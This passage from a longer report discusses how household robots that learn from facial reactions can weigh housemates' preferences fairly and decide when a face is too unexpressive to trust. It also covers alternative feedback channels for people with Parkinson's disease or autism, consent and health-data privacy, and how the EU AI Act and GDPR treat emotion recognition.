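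However, people in a household won't all have seen the same events. Suppose two housemates both rank the places for a mug, from worst to best, as the floor, the table, the shelf and the dishwasher. One has seen the robot use only the floor and the table, and the other only the shelf and the dishwasher. If the robot scales each person's scores from 0 to 1, the table gets 1 and the shelf gets 0, although both housemates prefer the shelf. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) proves that this kind of failure affects a broad class of methods that scale each person's scores separately. The robot has to scale them jointly, so it needs some events that connect one person's scores to another's.

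Even the best version of equal say is unfair to someone who cares more about everything. If B has arthritis and finds most of the robot's mistakes painful to correct, B's wishes arguably should count for more. Some people see this limit as an advantage because it stops one person with extremely strong preferences from deciding everything. Raw facial scores would not solve the problem, because they would give the right weights only if B cared a quarter as much as A, and a still face is poor evidence of that. A builder who wants to give B more or less weight needs a reason like the arthritis.

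To break the tie over the mugs, the robot could look for a compromise by multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them. If each person's preferred place is worth 1 and the other place 0, both the shelf and the dishwasher score 1 × 0 = 0. Alternating between them scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Aziz notes that the winning option doesn't depend on anyone's scale. If B cared four times as much, every product would be four times as large and alternating would still win. However, A and B may find it more annoying to look for mugs in two places than to have them all in the wrong place.

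## When the face is not enough: other channels, consent and law

Calibration and fair weighting only help if a teacher's face carries some information about what the robot did. Some faces carry almost none, and a robot that keeps watching them will learn from noise. Its builder needs a rule for when to stop using a teacher's face, and other ways for those teachers to give feedback. In Europe, the law may also determine whether the robot is allowed to read faces at all.

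### When to stop

The rule depends on the ratio of gain to noise, g/σ, measured after calibration and on whichever facial movements suit the teacher best. Its sign doesn't matter, because the robot can reverse a negative gain like teacher C's. If the robot averages m independent reactions to the same action, it will be right about 98% of the time about whether the teacher liked it, provided that

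(|g|/σ) × √m ≥ 2

A robot needs one reaction from Teacher A and four from Teacher B. Based on the experiments that Reisenzein and colleagues reviewed, it would need four to nine reactions to read typical amusement, and 107 to read annoyance if it showed as faintly as anger did in those experiments.

The builder first decides how many reactions the robot can afford to collect before it has to get something right. For the mugs, 25 might be fine. The face then needs a ratio of at least 2/√25, or 0.4. To check, the robot can collect 4m answers from the teacher, estimate the ratio from them, and stop relying on the face if the estimate is less than half of what it needs. This rule drops a face that carries no information about 95% of the time, and wrongly drops one that is just good enough about 3% to 5% of the time. (The answers have to be different from the ones the builder used to fit the reaction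 mapping, or the ratio will look too high.)

| Reactions the robot can wait for | Ratio the face needs | Answers needed for the check | Time at two questions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 16 | 8 days |
| 25 | 0.4 | 100 | 50 days |
| 100 | 0.2 | 400 | 200 days |

A robot that collects 100 answers to check whether a person's face is a reliable guide could have used those answers to settle most of what it wanted to know. It makes more sense for a new robot to start by asking, treat the face as unproven, and use each answer both as an instruction and as a test of the face. People who already know that their faces don't move should be able to skip the test.

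A person may need more than one ratio. The less expressive people whom Gross et al. filmed showed their positive feelings but not their negative ones, so a robot could rely on such a person's smiles and ask about everything else. Teacher F, whose medicine wears off, needs one ratio for when it is working and another for when it is not.

### Asking people to show more

A builder might want to tell people to exaggerate their facial expressions. The best evidence on this comes from the museum experiment by Li and colleagues, in which some visitors believed their faces would help train a game character, although only their key presses did. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because newer systems read faces in real time.

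The researchers analysed 498 of the 561 visitors, aged 6 to 72, and tracked 512 points on each face for a second before and after every key press. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard ranking their character against those of their family or friends. A model not trained on a visitor's data then predicted whether each of that visitor's key presses was positive or negative.

| | Not told that faces count | Told that faces count |
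|---|---|---|
| No leaderboard | 66% | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% | 78% |

Telling visitors to use their faces added four or five percentage points, and the leaderboard added seven or eight. The instruction made visitors move their mouths more, while competition increased movement over almost the whole face. Giving people a reason to care therefore helped more than telling them to be expressive. The key press also marked when the model should analyze the face, a cue that a household robot wouldn't have.

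An instruction to exaggerate facial expressions is hardest for the people whose expressions are already hard to read. Many people with Parkinson's disease can't exaggerate much, because the disease often affects deliberate movement too. Autistic people can follow the instruction and still have their expressions misread by the software. People with paralysed faces can't follow it at all.

It can also increase the influence of people who were already easy to read. Suppose A's wishes count four times as much as B's on raw scores. If A then doubles the size of every reaction and B can't, A's wishes will count eight times as much. When A gets tired of exaggerating, the robot will infer that A has stopped caring. Li and colleagues gave visitors no practice partly because they worried that people would tire of making faces, though the sessions lasted only 15 minutes.

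### Other ways to give feedback

If the face fails the test, the robot needs another channel that doesn't fail for the same reason. Pettinati and Arkin (2018), in *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, describe masking in early Parkinson's disease as limiting expression across all nonverbal channels. Prenger and colleagues also list difficulty producing emotional speech among the disease's symptoms. Adding tone of voice to a face-reading robot may therefore do little for someone with a masked face, although it might help other people.

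| Channel | What the robot can learn | With Parkinson's disease | With autism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons | Good or bad, with little doubt | Tremor can make small buttons hard to press | Poor coordination is a problem for some |
| Words | Good or bad, and often why | Software may mishear quiet or slurred speech | Some people speak little or not at all |
| Tone of voice | A rough sign of feeling | Often flatter, like the face | Intonation may differ from what software expects |
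| Gesture | Clear if deliberate, ambiguous if not | Often smaller and slower | Gestures may be fewer or different |
| Gaze | What the person is attending to | Eye movements can be slower | Eye contact often differs |
| Correction by hand | What was wrong and what would be right | Stiffness and tremor get in the way | Poor coordination is a problem for some |
| Answers to the robot's questions | Whatever it asks about | The person may need more time | Questions about feelings may be hard to answer |

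These are tendencies, and few of them come from studies of people teaching robots, so a builder still has to find out what suits each person.

Buttons are the clearest channel, but the museum visitors pressed keys more than 400 times each on average, and people are unlikely to keep doing that for years with a robot that loads their dishwasher.

A correction by hand gives the robot the most information. An owner who moves a mug from the shelf to the dishwasher shows the robot both that the shelf was wrong and where the mug belongs. But the owner has to be able to do the task. Someone with stiff hands may leave the mug where it is, and the robot shouldn't take that as approval.

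Asking the user avoids many of these problems. If an answer is right 95% of the time, one answer is worth about three of B's facial reactions, or about 72 reactions from someone whose annoyance barely shows. Stiber and colleagues built a robot arm that asks when the user's face or a stray remark suggests a problem. It detected errors about two seconds sooner than an arm that waited for people to report them. The waiting arm also missed about 8% of the errors in the packing task.

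Some people wouldn't have reported the errors themselves. One participant hadn't planned to mention a mistake because they doubted the robot could fix it. Another felt uncomfortable telling the robot it had made a mistake, and was relieved when it noticed. Stiber and colleagues recommend that robots offer several direct and indirect ways to give feedback.

The arm that asks will rarely question somebody who has a still face and is reluctant to complain, even though such people most need to be asked. A robot can correct for this by also asking at random moments and whenever it is unsure what its owner wants. The participants were aged 19 to 55, so the study doesn't show how well this would work for older people with masked faces.

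When housemates use different channels, the robot shouldn't just add up the messages. If it reads 70 reactions from A's face in a week and B presses a button 10 times, B's wishes shouldn't count for a seventh as much as A's.

### Robots that show what a masked face doesn't

Some researchers have tried to use a robot to restore the missing signals. Arkin's *Ameliorating Patient-Caregiver Stigma in Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease using Robot co-Mediators* sets out the plan for a five-year project at Georgia Tech and Tufts University. A small humanoid robot would sit in on conversations between a patient and a caregiver. If the caregiver seemed to misjudge how the patient felt, the robot would show the feeling through its posture and its distance from the patient and caregiver. It would work out the feeling from sensors for signals such as heart rate and sweating, from the patient's words where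 possible, and from a hand-held paddle that lets the patient signal directly.

*Using topic modeling to infer the emotional state of people* (Valenti, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, 2019) describes software from the Tufts group that estimates emotion from what people with Parkinson's disease say. In a later paper, *Emotion Expression in a Socially Assistive Robot for Persons with Parkinson's Disease*, Valenti, Block and colleagues connected similar software to a Nao robot. The software rates each remark on a five-step scale from negative to positive, and the robot raises its arms for positive remarks or droops for negative ones. A simulated spring smooths the changes, so that one misheard sentence doesn't swing the robot's gestures from one extreme to the other. Viewers saw a closer connection between the gestures and the speaker's words when the software chose the gestures than when the robot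 moved at random. However, the viewers came from the general population, and a trial with patients and caregivers was planned but had not yet been run.

Pettinati and Arkin's model of when the robot should step in looks for signs of trouble, such as a caregiver who looks away or raises their voice, or a patient who hardly speaks. It also counts a lack of emotional expression as a problem, and responds by encouraging the person to reflect on their feelings. A masked face alone could trigger this response. The planned test has a similar flaw, since it treats human observers' labels as the truth, and even clinicians misread masked faces. Shim's *Intervening Ethical Governor* reports an evaluation of a related model through interviews with people aged 60 or over who had watched videos of simulated interventions.

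None of this shows yet that such a robot helps patients. A builder of a learning robot can still borrow the idea of relying on the patient's words and a simple hand control. But the robot would have to work out what each remark is about, since "what a lovely morning" is positive but has nothing to do with the mugs. The builder would also be wise to let patients see how the robot has interpreted them before it acts out their feelings in front of someone else.

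### Disclosing a diagnosis, or calibrating everyone

A calibrated robot stores a description of how its owner's face moves, which can hint at a diagnosis. For example, it might show that someone's smiles have shrunk over two years. F needs different settings when the medicine wears off, so the record of when the robot switched settings is almost a medication timetable.

A still face is usually only a weak hint of Parkinson's disease. Suppose 2.5% of people over 65 have the disease, half of them have masked faces, and 10% of everyone else that age have equally still faces. About 11% of the people with still faces would then have the disease. Diagnosing it from a still face would be wrong nearly nine times out of ten, but 11% is still more than four times the rate for the age group, and the robot's owner may not want anyone else to know about the higher risk.

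The robot could ask people about their health when they set it up. It would then learn straight away that F's face changes during the day, which it might otherwise take months to discover. But it's hard to predict from a diagnosis how a particular face moves, and people shouldn't have to disclose an illness to get a robot that works.

Calibrating everyone the same way avoids singling anyone out, and it helps people who don't know that their faces are hard to read. However, the robot also collects revealing information from every owner, including those who would never have chosen to disclose it. On balance, calibrating everyone is still the better default, provided the robot keeps the profile on the device, deletes the video, and lets its owner inspect or erase the profile. The robot can ask everyone practical questions instead of medical ones, such as "Would you rather I asked you than watched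 your face?" and "Are there times of day when your face shows less?"

Consent also means little if the robot works less well for people who refuse. An owner who covers the camera should have as much say over what the robot does with the mugs as one who doesn't. The consent of other people in the room matters too. Li and colleagues discarded the data of five visitors who lacked parental consent, but a household robot may film visiting children without anyone having thought about consent.

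### What European law allows

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the changes that took effect in July 2026 added new prohibitions but did not change the wording of this one.

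The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain the reasoning by quoting a recital, one of the Act's introductory statements of purpose. The recital expresses serious concerns about the science behind emotion recognition, because expressions vary considerably across cultures and situations and even within one person. It also warns of discriminatory outcomes and notes that workers and students have less power than the people who would be watching them. The evidence on faces supports the concern about variation, though differences between individuals seem to matter more than differences between cultures.

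The guidelines aren't binding, but they interpret the ban broadly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that a workplace includes any physical or virtual space where people work, and that the ban also covers job applicants. The exceptions are narrow. The safety exception covers protecting life and health but not property, and the medical exception doesn't cover monitoring stress or burnout. A factory robot that stops when a worker looks alarmed might qualify, but one that watches faces to learn how to pack boxes better probably wouldn't. In 2020, Li and colleagues suggested that robot language tutors could learn from children's faces, but the ban is now an obstacle to this in European schools.

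The ban doesn't cover customers or people at home. But a private home is also a workplace for a cleaner or a paid carer. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* makes a similar point about shops, where a system that watches customers needs safeguards against detecting the staff's emotions. A household robot should probably be able to ignore the faces of people who are paid to be there.

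Where the ban doesn't apply, the Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk. The 2026 amendment postponed the resulting duties, such as checking training data for bias, to 2 December 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. It did not postpone the duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating on them, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. That duty falls on organisations using the system, not private individuals, so the Act doesn't require an owner to warn dinner guests.

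The Act also bans systems that use people's faces to infer their race. A robot that guessed its owner's ethnic group to choose its settings might break this rule as well as working badly.

### Whether approval is an emotion

A robot that infers "she didn't want the mug there" may or may not be inferring an emotion, and the answer could decide whether a company can use the robot in the workplace. The EU AI Act's list of emotions, which isn't exhaustive, includes satisfaction, amusement and anger, but not approval. Detecting a smile or frown doesn't count as emotion recognition unless the system uses it to identify or infer an emotion.

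A builder could argue that the robot doesn't infer emotions, because its reaction mapping turns facial movements into the probability that the robot has made a mistake, which is a fact about the robot. The builder could also argue that what someone wants done with a mug is closer to an intention than an emotion. The Act's definition of emotion recognition systems covers "emotions or intentions", but the ban mentions only emotions.

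These arguments look weak. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the guidelines treat attitudes as equivalent to emotions, so that companies can't escape the ban by changing their terminology. Disapproval of what a robot did is naturally called an attitude. The Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban covers intentions too. It is also unclear whether the ban applies when inferring emotions is only a secondary function, as with a robot whose main job is packing boxes.

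Until a court or regulator settles this, a builder should assume that learning from workers' or students' faces is prohibited. At home, the argument about intentions helps little, because the definition that makes a system high-risk includes intentions. Buttons and plain answers are much less of a problem, because the ban concerns inferences from biometric data such as facial images, and the guidelines exclude emotions inferred from written text. The ban also covers emotions inferred from tone of voice.

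### Data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still applies alongside the AI Act, and it prohibits companies from processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A facial profile might count as health data even though it only hints at an illness. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice decided that orders for medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even though the customer may be buying them for someone else. A record of when F's medicine wears off seems to reveal at least as much about F's health.

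Whether the profile also counts as biometric data differs between the GDPR and the AI Act. Under the GDPR, biometric data must allow or confirm someone's unique identification, while the AI Act's definition has no such condition. Ordinary personal data still needs care. In a 2022 case about a bank that analysed emotions in telephone calls, the Hungarian data protection authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data and still found that the bank had broken the rules.

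A new article in the 2026 amendment helps with testing by letting companies process sensitive data, including health data, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. For systems that aren't high-risk, the bias must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The article singles out systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, and a robot that learns from reactions to its own behaviour is one of these. To check whether the robot misreads people with Parkinson's disease, a builder could therefore recruit some and record their diagnoses, if synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't be enough. The builder would have to secure the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once the bias was corrected.

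That last condition makes the article a poor fit for calibration, since a robot needs its owner's profile for as long as it reads the owner's face. Explicit consent is a more natural basis for keeping the profile. The owner can withdraw consent at any time, and the robot then has to rely on buttons and questions, so the builder needs to make those work well even for people whose faces are easy to read.
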